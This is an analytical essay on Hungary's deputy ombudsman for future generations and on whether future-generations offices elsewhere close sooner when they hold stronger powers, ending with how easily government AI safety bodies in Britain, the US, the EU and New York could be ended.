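Fülöp resigned after eight months as deputy, giving notice on 29 August 2012 with effect from 1 September. He had to send even his resignation letter to the Speaker of parliament through the Commissioner. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office*, a notice based on information from the Commissioner, describes the procedure but gives no reason for the resignation.

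His earlier objections to working inside a hierarchy and the loss of about nine-tenths of his staff may explain why he resigned. His court motion had also failed in June, ten weeks before he resigned, leaving him no legal way to restore the old office.

The law gave the Commissioner, Máté Szabó, thirty days to propose a successor, and parliament elected Marcel Szabó, an international lawyer, on 8 October 2012. According to *Prof. Marcel Szabó*, his official CV from the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, he had been a ministerial commissioner in the Ministry of Public Administration and Justice since 2011, responsible for natural resources that cross Hungary's borders. He had also represented the government at the International Court of Justice in The Hague until that October.

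The deputy came to the post straight from working for the government whose decisions he would have to criticise. He also had relevant experience. He had worked for years on the dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube, and in 2011 he had advised Fülöp's staff on a statement about the Danube valley. In December 2016 he became a judge on the Constitutional Court. Parliament elects those judges, so a deputy who hopes for such a career has a reason not to offend the majority. There is no evidence that this affected his work, but an independent post would ideally not create that incentive.

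The next deputy was Gyula Bándi, who had founded a training programme for environmental lawyers. László Székely, then the Commissioner, nominated him in December 2016, and parliament elected him for six years on 21 February 2017. Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman* reports a secret ballot of 178 votes to 5. That was more votes than the governing parties had, so a good part of the opposition must have supported him. Bándi named animal protection, air pollution, soil and energy efficiency as his main concerns.

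Bándi was still in the post in November 2026, more than three years after his first term was due to end. Parliament has twice chosen a deputy from the law faculty of Pázmány Péter Catholic University, where both Bándi and Marcel Szabó taught.

Hungary's parliament replaced Fülöp within about five weeks and Marcel Szabó within about three months, whereas in Israel the Speaker could end an office by leaving it vacant.

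### The deputy's part in court rulings

The deputies' clearest achievements were at the Constitutional Court, which began to spell out what the new constitution's clauses on future generations mean. Krajnyák describes four decisions in which the deputy played some part.

| Published | Subject and outcome | The deputy's part |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Sale of protected Natura 2000 land without safeguards: unconstitutional | Sent the court a written opinion together with the Commissioner |
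| September 2018 | Unlimited drilling of wells into groundwater: unconstitutional | The President of the Republic brought the case, and both he and the court cited the deputy's opinion |
| March 2019 | Publication of environmental findings in official decisions: the law needed to be clearer | Had argued that access to such information was part of the right to a healthy environment |
| July 2020 | Weaker protection of forests: provisions annulled | Asked the Commissioner to bring the case |

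In the 2018 decision, the court relied on the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, who argues that each generation should leave the next a comparable range of options, quality of life and access to natural resources. It also made precaution a constitutional test, so lawmakers must consider serious environmental risks before the damage is certain.

The 2020 decision went further by treating the state as a trustee that holds the nation's natural heritage for later generations and can use it only in ways that do not endanger its long-term survival. The state may have to protect that heritage even against the economic interests of people alive now. The judges also described the Commissioner and the deputy together as playing "a crucial institutional role" in protecting natural and cultural assets.

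The constitution's drafters had left out principles such as precaution despite Fülöp's advice, but the court read them into the text, partly in response to his successors' opinions. Krajnyák reasonably counts this as a success for the office. Marcel Szabó may also have contributed as a judge, since he had joined the court ten months before the 2017 decision, but he was one of fifteen.

These rulings are weak evidence that the merger improved the office, because the new constitution's clauses took effect at the same time. An independent commissioner with the same constitution could have sent the same opinions and would not have needed permission to petition the court.

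The court can also apply the clauses without the deputy leading. In 2025 it annulled a paragraph of Hungary's 2020 climate law for violating the principles of fairness between generations, precaution and prevention. According to 24.hu's *Lejár a határidő az Alaptörvény-ellenes klímatörvény módosítására* (2026), the judges held that parliament must give the interests of present and future generations equal weight when it sets climate commitments. They gave parliament until 30 June 2026 to pass better rules, but it missed the deadline. mfor.hu's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a hazai klímavédelem, a kormány térfelén pattog a labda* reported that parliament might vote on a new climate law in November.

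### How the forest ruling came undone

The 2020 victory on forests lasted until 2022, when the government used its emergency powers to issue a decree widely permitting clear-cutting, on the grounds that people needed firewood. Opposition members took the decree to the Constitutional Court, which did not rule on its substance for three years.

In 2025 parliament turned the decree into a permanent law. President Tamás Sulyok vetoed it and warned that weakening nature protection might be unconstitutional. Parliament corrected only formal mistakes and kept the clear-cutting. The court then closed the opposition's case because the decree it concerned no longer existed.

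Portfolio's *Két, még az Orbán-kormány ügyében hozott jogszabály miatt fordult Alkotmánybírósághoz az ombudsman* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commissioner, Imre Juhász, asked the Constitutional Court to annul the clear-cutting rules, as his deputy, Bándi, had proposed. A second petition concerned a decree that declares gas and oil extraction in Natura 2000 areas to be of overriding public interest, even where extraction would significantly affect strictly protected species. Portfolio linked the timing of the petitions to Juhász, a former constitutional judge who had taken over the office in late September 2025.

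The Commissioner's petition came four years after the clear-cutting decree. Fülöp could have gone to the court in the first week. The delay fits Fülöp's warning about hierarchy, but Portfolio's account gives no date for Bándi's first request, so we can't tell how much of the delay was due to the Commissioners. By the time of the petition, Juhász had also been in office for more than a year, and the government that made the rules had lost power seven months earlier, so challenging its laws was much easier politically.

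A faster petition might not have saved the forests. The opposition petitioned early, and the court left the case undecided until it lapsed. The court has no deadline for deciding the Commissioner's petitions, so the new ones could wait as well. An official with an independent right to go to court still depends on judges who are willing to decide.

### Proposals and reports

The deputies' work on legislation has had mixed results. In 2019 Bándi published a proposal on who should pay for environmental damage. He wanted businesses to give financial guarantees, the state to set money aside for emergencies and for damage by unknown polluters, and the land register to record contamination. He also wanted a law on pollution from earlier decades, because the EU's directive on environmental liability does not cover damage from before 30 April 2007.

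Several ministries, the Prosecutor General's Office and environmental groups contributed to the proposal, but parliament had not adopted it when Krajnyák wrote in 2023. The problem remained in October 2026, when the Constitutional Court annulled part of a groundwater decree in a case about the failure to clean up an old gasworks in Budapest's Óbuda district.

Bándi did better in 2020 with a bill that split up water management to make irrigation wells easier to build. He objected that groundwater was a single resource whatever people used it for. The final law was better than the draft, according to the Commissioner's report for that year, but it left the government to resolve some of his concerns.

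The deputies also wrote reports on national parks (2014), a rare species of mole rat (2015), soil (2016), groundwater (2017), waste collection (2018) and landscape (2021). In 2018 Bándi proposed making Lake Balaton a legal person, as New Zealand had done with the Whanganui River. Marcel Szabó started an international network of institutions for future generations in 2014. Hungary later wrote a report for the United Nations and attached the deputy's review of the country's progress on water, energy, cities, consumption and land.

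Krajnyák says she chose her examples from the deputies' achievements, so they cannot show how often authorities ignored the deputies. The independent office had published case figures, which made this easier to check.

### The case that the office survived

Krajnyák concludes that the deputy's powers are still significant, even compared with similar offices abroad. Several facts support her conclusion. The constitution names the post, each deputy has needed a two-thirds vote, and parliament has filled the post whenever it fell vacant. The deputy can propose laws and has successfully gone to the Constitutional Court through the Commissioner. CONVERGE found that the earlier independent office also had limited influence on legislation.

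The merged office may also bring in more cases, because a deputy inside a well-known institution can learn from complaints that people would not have thought to send to a specialist. Complaints to the ombudsman rose from 5,191 in 2011 to 7,049 in 2012, but those totals cover every kind of complaint, and Máté Szabó attributed the rise partly to the economic crisis.

This case is convincing for advising on laws and interpreting the constitution, where the office remained useful after the merger. It is much weaker for the local disputes that made up most of Fülöp's caseload, because the merger left the deputy with fewer people and less power to act.

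### The Commissioner's lower international grade

The deputy's strongest options depend on the Commissioner, so the Commissioner's independence matters. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions grades its members on how well they meet United Nations standards of independence. In June 2021 its accreditation committee recommended lowering Hungary's Commissioner from A to B, and the downgrade took effect in 2022. Members with a B can take part in the alliance but cannot vote.

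The committee found that the Commissioner, then Ákos Kozma, had not done or said enough about the rights of ethnic minorities, LGBTI people, refugees and migrants. It also criticised his reluctance to address media pluralism, pressure on civil society and the independence of judges. The committee thought this showed a lack of independence.

None of these complaints concerned the environment. Krajnyák notes that the alliance itself cited the deputy's review of sustainable development in 2021, the year of the committee's recommendation. A deputy can evidently do respected work under a Commissioner whom other institutions consider too cautious. This becomes harder when his work requires a legal challenge to something the government cares about, because the Commissioner has to sign it.

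### The change of government in 2026

Fidesz lost the election of 12 April 2026 after sixteen years in power. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won two-thirds of the seats, so it can change the constitution without other parties' votes, as Fidesz could in 2011.

On 22 June the government published a seventeenth amendment to the constitution and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz and its ally KDNP boycotted the sitting (24.hu, *Véget ér Sulyok Tamás államfői megbízatása*, 2026). It took effect after the official gazette published it on 18 July (Simon, *Kihirdették a Magyar Közlönyben a 17. Alaptörvény-módosítást*, 2026).

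The amendment ended President Sulyok's term early and set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four judges, including the court's president, from 1 September. Neither 24.hu's summary nor the longer list in Magyar Nemzet's *Csendes demonstrációt tartottak a Kossuth téren, az ellentüntetők azért hangoskodtak* (2026) includes any change to the ombudsman or the deputies. Juhász and Bándi stayed in office.

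Fidesz had restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws, but the court has since regained it in full. So a Commissioner could now challenge a budget that puts unfair costs on later generations, and the deputy could ask him to.

The first draft would also have removed the two-thirds requirement for the law protecting national assets. That requirement is in the article that obliges managers of those assets to consider future generations. András Schiffer, a lawyer and former leader of the green party LMP, objected to the removal in Mandiner's *Az Alaptörvény 17. módosítása nem számolja fel a NER eredendő bűnét* (2026). Parliament's legislative committee then backed a change that kept the requirement, according to Origo's *Alaptörvény* (2026).

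The way the government removed the President is less encouraging for anyone with a fixed term. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Hungary: Rushed Constitutional Changes Undermine Rule of Law*, compared the plan for the judges with Fidesz's lowering of the judicial retirement age in 2011, and said the removals lacked proper safeguards. Schiffer also criticised the government for ending terms that were meant to outlast a single parliament.

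The justice minister, Márta Görög, defended the amendment in parliament by arguing that institutions had served one political will for sixteen years and that the same majority had chosen the people who ran them, according to mfor.hu's *Megindokolta Görög Márta, miért kell hozzányúlni az alaptörvényhez*. This is partly true, but someone could make the same argument against the Commissioner, whom the previous parliament also elected.

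The government plans a new constitution after a longer consultation. That will reopen the article that creates the single Commissioner and the two deputies, so parliament could restore a separate commissioner for future generations, keep the deputy or drop the post. No published account of the amendment or the consultation mentions a proposal on this. The new government has re-established a separate environment ministry, and its minister, László Gajdos, told 24.hu that he wanted to be the government's conscience. A sympathetic minister may achieve more while in office than a deputy ombudsman, but he cannot investigate his own government independently, and the prime minister can replace him.

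## Whether stronger powers shorten an office's life: evidence from other countries

Hungary's deputy post has weaker powers than the independent commissioner had, and it has already lasted much longer. Israel's commission also had unusual powers, and it closed after five years. Several researchers have concluded from these two cases that giving a future-generations office hard powers provokes politicians into abolishing it. If they are right, anyone designing such an office has to give up some influence for it to survive.

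### Where the claim comes from

Von Knebel's 2023 comparison of nine institutions is usually cited for the claim that stronger powers shorten an office's life. Averchenkova and colleagues repeated the claim in June 2026, writing that the Israeli and Hungarian offices had a suspensive veto and a right to take legal action, and that both closed after people came to see them as too intrusive. The reasoning is that elected politicians will object whenever an unelected official uses real power.

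Von Knebel's scores are a poor test of this. Longevity counted towards them, so they cannot show whether an office's powers shortened its life.

For International IDEA, Averchenkova and a co-author also interviewed seven practitioners, researchers and advocates in March and April 2026. They worried more about politics than about the offices' powers. They most consistently named support from several parties as a protection, and many also wanted a basis in legislation. Several thought the Welsh commissioner should have stronger means of enforcement, so they probably didn't expect such powers to get the office closed. However, they work in this field and have reasons to want stronger offices.

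Older versions of the claim rest on the same two closures. *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (2024), by the political scientist Michael Rose, lists several scholars who generalised from Israel and Hungary. They include Jones, O'Brien and Ryan in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2024), the book version of their 2018 article, although they also studied Singapore, Finland, Scotland and Wales. An Emerging Europe article, *Who speaks for tomorrow?*, links the Hungarian commissioner's 200 or more cases a year to how quickly he lost his powers. These repetitions can make the evidence look larger than it is, because they all trace back to Shoham and Fülöp.

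### Rose's two comparisons

The most systematic work on the question is Rose's *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (2024). Rose searched the 84 countries and territories that Freedom House, an American democracy organisation, rated as free. He looked for staffed public bodies that had regular access to government or parliament and were meant to bring the interests of future people into decisions across many policy areas. He found 25 in 17 countries, and 16 of the bodies still existed in 2022.

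He then scored each body out of 21 for its formal capacity to influence decisions. A body earned points for each kind of instrument it had, each stage of policymaking it could take part in and each branch of government it could reach, and up to three points for its legal basis. It earned one more point for a hard power, by which he meant anything the other side could not ignore, such as going to court, suspending a decision, or making recommendations that the authorities had to answer in writing.

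Hungary's commissioner scored 19 and Israel's 15, the two highest totals, and both offices no longer existed. The weakest bodies had also closed, including a "future office" in Liechtenstein that scored 5.

Rose's other paper compares eight independent offices, which he calls guardians. He left out an interim Welsh commissioner who served from 2011 to 2015. He counted an office as strong if it had a hard power and an act of parliament behind it. Three offices qualified, of which Hungary's and Israel's had closed and Wales's survived. Of the five weaker offices, France's and the United Kingdom's had closed, while Canada's, Malta's and the Hungarian deputy's survived.

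He concluded that guardians with moderate power seem to last longest, since closures occurred among both the weaker and the stronger ones. He also found that all four closures came near a change of government, and that the two guardians not based on an act of parliament both ended. A link to the constitution did not protect Hungary's guardian.

Rose's score is a rough measure, as he acknowledges. Running a press office earns one point, the same as examining draft laws. The score also counts only the powers an office had in law, so it doesn't measure how much the office actually annoyed anyone.

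### Eight offices side by side

The table compares the two closed offices with six others. Rose's data do not include the New Zealand or American bodies. He excluded bodies confined to narrowly environmental policy, which probably explains New Zealand's absence, and the American office had no mandate for future generations.

| Body | Years alive | Strongest power | Who appoints | Who pays | Legal protection | Party support | Ending |
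|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | 2001–2006 | Time to prepare before a committee debate | Speaker, with the House Committee | Knesset | Ordinary law | Six sponsors from one opposition party | Speaker named no successor |
| Hungary's commissioner | 2008–2011 | Going to court | Parliament | Parliament | Ordinary law, tied to a constitutional right | Almost unanimous | Parliament made it a deputy post |
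| Wales's commissioner | Since 2016 | Reviews that public bodies must answer | Welsh ministers | Welsh Government | Ordinary law | Labour-led government, some support beyond it | Still working |
| New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment | Since 1987 | Investigating and demanding information | Governor-General, on parliament's recommendation | Parliament | Ordinary law | Both main parties have kept it in government | Still working |
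| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | Statements to other committees | Parliament, from its own members | Parliament | Parliament's rules of procedure | Members from across the parties | Still working |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Advice and monitoring | UK and devolved governments | The same governments | Agreement between governments | Mainly Labour | New government stopped its funding |
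| France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations | 1993–1995 | Advice | The executive | The government | Decree | Created under a Socialist president | Its president resigned and nobody filled the seats |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | 1974–1995 | Research reports | Board of members of Congress | Congress | Ordinary law | Equal numbers from both parties on the board | Congress stopped its funding but kept its law |

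None of the three bodies at the bottom of the table could stop anything. Politicians ended two by cutting off their funding and the third by leaving its posts unfilled.

The Office of Technology Assessment is the closest American parallel to Israel's office. Congress created it by law in 1972 to give members independent advice about new technologies, and it began work in 1974. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between Democrats and Republicans so that neither party could control it. It wrote more than 700 reports. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising smaller government, then eliminated the office's budget of about 20 million dollars a year. It closed in September 1995.

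The US Office of Technology Assessment could not delay a bill or make anyone answer a recommendation. Some Republicans still resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme, so it made enemies through advice alone. Yariv Levin had much the same complaint about Israel's commission. The rule that stronger powers shorten an office's life doesn't account for this kind of conflict.

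Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so reviving the office would need only an appropriation, not a new statute. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee proposed 6 million dollars to restart it, but the final budget did not include the money, and supporters have not secured funding since.

The British commission had less legal protection. It rested on a framework agreement that the UK and devolved governments could change at any time, and it depended on them for its money. It had 60 staff, more than either the Israeli or the Hungarian office. The Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition that took office in May 2010 was cutting public spending and withdrew its support, and the commission closed in March 2011. According to Rose, the commission and the government had sometimes disagreed, but the commission's design posed no serious political threat.

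A presidential decree created France's council for future generations in March 1993, with the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau as its president. He resigned in protest in 1995 when the new French president, Jacques Chirac, resumed nuclear weapons tests. Nobody replaced him, and the council existed only on paper until 2003. A protest resignation does not always end an office. The members of Malta's Guardian of Future Generations stepped down over a tight budget in its first years, and the government responded with more money and staff. The French government let its council lapse, which suggests that it had little wish to keep it.

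New Zealand's commissioner can investigate, demand information and report to parliament, but cannot suspend a permit or overrule a minister. The post has lasted almost forty years, which fits the claim that stronger powers shorten an office's life, but its limited powers may not be the only reason. Parliament chooses the commissioner and sets the budget, so the ministers whose work he examines control neither, and governments led by both main parties have kept the post.

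Finland's committee scored only 7 in Rose's count and is one of the two oldest bodies in his data. Its members are elected politicians who discuss possible futures 20 to 50 years ahead, respond to the government's report on the future and advise other committees. Parliament made the temporary committee permanent in 2000. Levin could not have objected that outsiders were taking over members' work, because the members do it themselves. However, a committee of politicians has less freedom to embarrass its members' parties.

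### The Welsh commissioner

Wales matters most for the claim that stronger powers shorten an office's life, because its commissioner has a hard power in Rose's sense and has survived for ten years. In 2014 the Welsh Government held a national conversation about what kind of country people wanted. The Well-being of Future Generations Act followed in 2015 and set seven long-term goals. According to Emerging Europe, the act requires 56 public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions.

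Section 20 of the act allows the commissioner to review how a public body is carrying out that duty and to make recommendations. The body must publish a response and give reasons if it rejects any of them, but it can reject them all. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, used the power twice in seven years, once to review public procurement and once to review the Welsh Government's working methods. She could not take a public body to court or suspend its decisions. A person close to the office told International IDEA that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening".

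The office achieved its best-known success without a section 20 review. The Welsh Government planned to spend 1.4 billion pounds on 22.5 kilometres of motorway around Newport, in south-east Wales. Howe argued that the road was incompatible with the act on environmental, financial and social grounds. She pointed out that a quarter of Welsh families had no car and said that better public transport would help them more. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road in 2019 and later said that the act had been instrumental in the decision.

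Howe's influence on that decision is uncertain. Drakeford also gave the road's cost and its damage to protected wetlands as reasons, and he could have reached the same conclusion without a commissioner. But the act gave opponents a legal duty to point to and Drakeford a principle to cite. Since then, the national transport plan has stopped treating new roads as the default. Shoham won his railway assets by arguing before a committee, mostly out of public view, whereas Howe campaigned openly, and the outcome made her office better known.

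She also built support inside the public service. Her office looked for what one interviewee called "frustrated champions", officials who already wanted to work differently but could not persuade their superiors. One, a director of estates, was moving his organisation to a new building and rewrote the buying rules so that the furniture was recycled and the carpets came from a social enterprise that uses its profits to carpet poorer families' homes. Other organisations then asked how to copy him. Officials like these would notice if the office closed, and Shoham had few such officials in Israeli ministries.

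The courts have been less helpful. A High Court judge in 2019 described the Welsh act as "vague, general and aspirational", according to an article in Australian Times. The article's writer thought weak enforcement might be an advantage, given what happened in Israel and Hungary, and that stronger powers might follow later. The sensible version of the claim about hard powers is that an office could first win allies and then gain stronger powers. It is too early to tell from Wales whether this works.

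The office's funding is a weaker point. Howe's budget peaked at 1.8 million pounds, and Rose counted 28 staff. Accounting rules stop the office from carrying money over between years for section 20 reviews, so a large review competes for funds with the office's other work that year. Welsh ministers also appoint the commissioner, and they, parliament and the auditor general must all approve the budget every year. A hostile government could therefore weaken the office without repealing the act.

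In 2026 the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee reviewed the act's first ten years. Drawing on that review and their own interviews, Averchenkova and colleagues reported that the commissioner had influenced transport, the new school curriculum and a basic income pilot, though they warned that it is hard to separate the act's effects from other causes. One interviewee thought the impact had taken at least eight years to become measurable. The Israeli and Hungarian offices had five and four years before politicians closed them, so by that estimate their impact would not yet have been measurable even if they had been doing as well as the Welsh one.

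Several people wanted further changes, including a right for the commissioner to start legal challenges, a parliamentary committee for future generations, and appointment by parliament instead of by ministers. If Wales made all of these changes, its commissioner's role would be much more like Fülöp's, and there would be a new test of the claim that stronger powers shorten an office's life.

Labour had led every Welsh government since 1999, so until the election of May 2026 the commissioner had worked only under the party that created the post. Two interviewees, speaking shortly before the vote, thought it could be a turning point for the office's political support. The election did not itself change the act or shorten the term of Howe's successor, Derek Walker. His seven-year term began in March 2023 and ends in early 2030, before the Welsh election due that May, so unless he leaves early,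 a government formed in this parliament will choose his successor. Before then, any loss of support is most likely to appear in the annual budget.

### Counting the endings

The data published with Rose's first paper can be used to count closures among bodies with and without hard powers. Four of the 25 bodies had a hard power: the Hungarian, Israeli and Welsh offices and Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development. Rose included the Belgian council because the government must give reasons when it departs from the council's recommendations. The council dates from 1997 and was still working in 2022. Averchenkova and colleagues overlooked it when they called the Welsh office the only working body with hard powers.

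The table below gives three ways of drawing the line, each with and without Israel among the offices that had hard powers.

| How the offices are divided | Closures with hard powers | Closures without |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 bodies, Rose's coding | 2 of 4 | 7 of 21 |
| The same, Israel recoded | 1 of 3 | 8 of 22 |
| Eight guardians, strong against weak | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| The same, Israel recoded | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
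| All 25 bodies, counting only powers to stop a decision or go to court | 2 of 2 | 7 of 23 |
| The same, Israel recoded | 1 of 1 | 8 of 24 |

By Rose's coding, two of the four bodies with hard powers closed, compared with seven of the other 21. With so few cases, this gap could easily be chance. If the nine closures had been spread at random across the 25 bodies, at least two would have been among the four with hard powers about 46 per cent of the time. If Israel is counted as lacking hard powers, the closure rates are 33 per cent for bodies with hard powers and 36 per cent for the others. Among the eight guardians, the rates are then equal.

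There is a good reason to score Israel lower. Rose explains in the notes to his data that the law did not specify how long the commissioner could take to prepare his opinion, which gave him a veto in practice though not in law. But the Hebrew statute left that to the committee's chair. Rose also gave Israel a point for access to the adoption of laws because of this veto. Removing the points for the veto, hard power and that access would lower Israel's total from 15 to 12, the same as Wales's and one less than the Hungarian deputy's. Only Hungary would then stand out at the top of the scale, and the idea that the strongest offices don't last would be based on one country.

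Another entry for Israel looks doubtful. Rose credits the commissioner with initiating 166 bills, of which 93 became law and 73 did not. Shoham told the Knesset in 2010 that his commission had dealt with 93 bills and made 73 recommendations on legislation. Those two numbers also add up to 166, so a mix-up seems likely.

The critics who spoke in October 2006 mostly said they had hardly noticed Shoham's work, which suggests they did not think he had a veto. This weakens one possible defence of Rose's coding, that reputation matters more than the wording of the law. In favour of that defence, Shoham did get concessions because chairs wanted to avoid delay, and foreign writers still describe his office as having a veto. If members of the Knesset believed this too, they might have resented a power he did not have.

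The definition of hard powers is as much of a problem as the Israeli case. Averchenkova and colleagues recommend a more restrained model than Israel's or Hungary's, in which governments must consider an office's advice and explain publicly when they do not follow it. Rose counts this duty as a hard power, which puts the recommended design in the group supposedly at greater risk. The two bodies that have it both still exist. A narrower definition, limited to stopping decisions or going to court, covers only the Israeli and Hungarian offices, both of which closed. Chance alone would produce that result about 12 per cent of the time.

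The comparison also includes the Israeli and Hungarian offices, although researchers based the claim that stronger powers shorten an office's life on noticing that these two had strong powers and had closed. A fair test would leave both out. Among the other 23 bodies, neither of the two with hard powers had closed, while seven of the 21 without them had. Two closures and two survivals are too few to prove or refute the claim.

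The claim has more support when closures are counted per year of operation, because the bodies differ so much in age. Belgium's council had existed for 26 years by 2022, while Hungary's commissioner was at risk of closure for only four. The four bodies with hard powers had two closures in 42 combined years of work, or one every 21 years. The other 21 bodies had seven closures in 350 years, or one every 50. This is the strongest statistical support for the claim in the data. Recoding Israel again removes most of it, since the rates become one closure every 37 years for bodies with hard powers and one every 44 for the others.

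Hungary is also hard to classify. Rose treats the deputy post as a new body, and so records a closure in 2011. Krajnyák treats the deputy's work as a continuation of the commissioner's. If she is right, politicians may respond to a strong office by weakening it but keeping it open, and a count of closures is a poor measure of this. The claim would then be better stated in terms of offices losing powers than of offices closing.

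### What else differed between the offices

The offices in Hungary and Israel differed from the surviving ones in more than their powers. Rose found that both countries set up their offices when growth was below average and unemployment above average, while Wales began in a good year. An office that starts when money is short may have less time to prove that it is worth its budget. Political conditions differed between the two countries, as the government that created Israel's office contained many parties and Hungary's contained few.

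Changes of government are probably the most important of these differences. All four guardians that closed did so near one, but governments change so often that the timing could easily be a coincidence. Finland's committee and New Zealand's commissioner have survived several changes. An office seems more likely to last if the new government feels that the office belongs to it too. In the United States, even a board divided equally between the parties did not create that feeling in 1995, because the Republicans who had sat on it were not the ones who wanted the savings.

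Hungary was the only country in the table to go through constitutional upheaval. The same reform removed officials whose powers were very different from Fülöp's, so he might well have lost his post in 2011 even without the right to go to court. If so, the powers that earned his office its high score did not contribute to its ending, and the one remaining strong example for the claim that stronger powers shorten an office's life is doubtful too.

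Five of Rose's nine closures came in 2010 and 2011, in Hungary, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta and the United Kingdom, when governments were still paying for the financial crisis. Four of these five bodies had no hard powers. Cheap, low-profile advisory bodies are easy to cut when money is short, which may be why Rose also found closures at the weak end of his scale. Finland's body scored low but has lasted a long time, which suggests that weak powers alone do not lead to closure.

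Bodies with stronger legal protection closed only somewhat less often. Three of the ten that rested on an act of parliament or the constitution closed, compared with six of the 15 that had a decree, a parliamentary rule or no legal basis. The clearest risk was having no legal basis. Three of the four such bodies ended, though one of those three was the interim Welsh commissioner.

Closure rates in Rose's data differ most by type of membership. Five of the nine bodies made up of independent experts closed, compared with two of the ten councils whose members came from employers, trade unions, churches, environmental groups and other organisations. Random closures would produce a gap this large about 13 per cent of the time, so it could be chance. But it fits what happened in Israel, where no outside group lost a seat when the commission closed. The Belgian council has members from outside organisations,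 so a minister who wanted to close it would have to explain the decision to the unions and employers who sit on it.

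## How exposed today's government AI bodies are to the same endings

In Rose's data, bodies with no legal basis ended most often, and the British and American bodies that test advanced AI models for their governments have no legal basis. Officials set them up by announcement and later changed their names and missions the same way. The European Union and New York State wrote the work of their own bodies into law. In October 2026, President Trump added a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

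### Five bodies compared

| Body | Legal basis | Who chooses the head | Who sets the budget | What it can compel | Easiest way to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own, since it is part of a ministry | Ministers and senior officials | The ministry, from money parliament votes | Nothing | A minister's decision |
| US center for AI standards (now CAISSI) | None of its own, since it is part of the Commerce Department | The department and, in practice, the White House | Congress, each year | Nothing | A decision by the commerce secretary, or a budget |
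| US Super Intelligence Force | A presidential announcement and a charter | The President | Not disclosed | Nothing | The President's decision |
| EU AI Office | A European Commission decision, with its tasks in the AI Act | The Commission | The Council and European Parliament, each year | Documents, access to models, corrections and fines | A Commission decision for the office, but only new EU law for its tasks |
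| New York's AI office | State law | The state's financial regulator, whom the governor appoints | The regulator and the state legislature | Safety disclosures and incident reports | A new state law, though a federal law could remove its work |

A British minister could therefore close the UK institute without asking parliament, and the American commerce secretary could close the US center without asking Congress. Congress could also end the center by refusing to fund it. Only legislation could remove the tasks of the European and New York offices, but a government could leave either one with too few staff to carry them out.

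### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and said it was not a regulator. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models that companies agree to share. It has even less formal protection than the Sustainable Development Commission had, because the commission rested on an agreement between the UK and devolved governments.

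In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. He added that its work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. Other critics suspected that Britain was adjusting to the new Trump administration, because the announcement came days after Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

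Both readings can be partly right. Testing for weapons and cyber risks was already a large part of the institute's work, so the new name described it fairly well. But the same minister could have removed those subjects as easily as he removed bias.

In late 2024, Kyle had promised a bill that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The government postponed the bill. Ministers wanted a broader law, and press reports attributed the delay partly to a wish to stay in step with Washington. The government had still not introduced the bill by late 2026, so the institute depends on ministers continuing to find it useful.

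Budgets for today's government AI bodies have been fairly generous. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, says the American center's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the UK institute. A larger staff makes closure more disruptive, but it did not prevent the closure of the Sustainable Development Commission.

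### The US center's three names

The Commerce Department created the American body in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute survived.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Administration officials said dropping the word "safety" reflected a move towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the center permanent, thought it had kept many of its functions.

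The center's next change of name followed an order from the President. On 29 September 2026 he told the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the order covers "non-statutory documents" and applies only as far as the law permits. By mid-October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The President's order was enough to replace the old name because Congress had never written it into law.

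### Who can remove the center's head

The center had two directors in 2026 and lost both. Collin Burns lasted days in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, relying on the Washington Post, reports that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for the AI company Anthropic. The concern may have been sincere, since the center tests Anthropic's models. But people who know how to test such models have often worked for the companies that build them.

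Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over as CAISI director and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head while the department looked for a permanent one. The department still had not filled the post permanently in November.

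Burns had none of Shoham's legal protection against dismissal. The American vacancy has been less damaging than the Israeli one, because an acting director can keep the center running for as long as the department wishes.

### The move towards the White House

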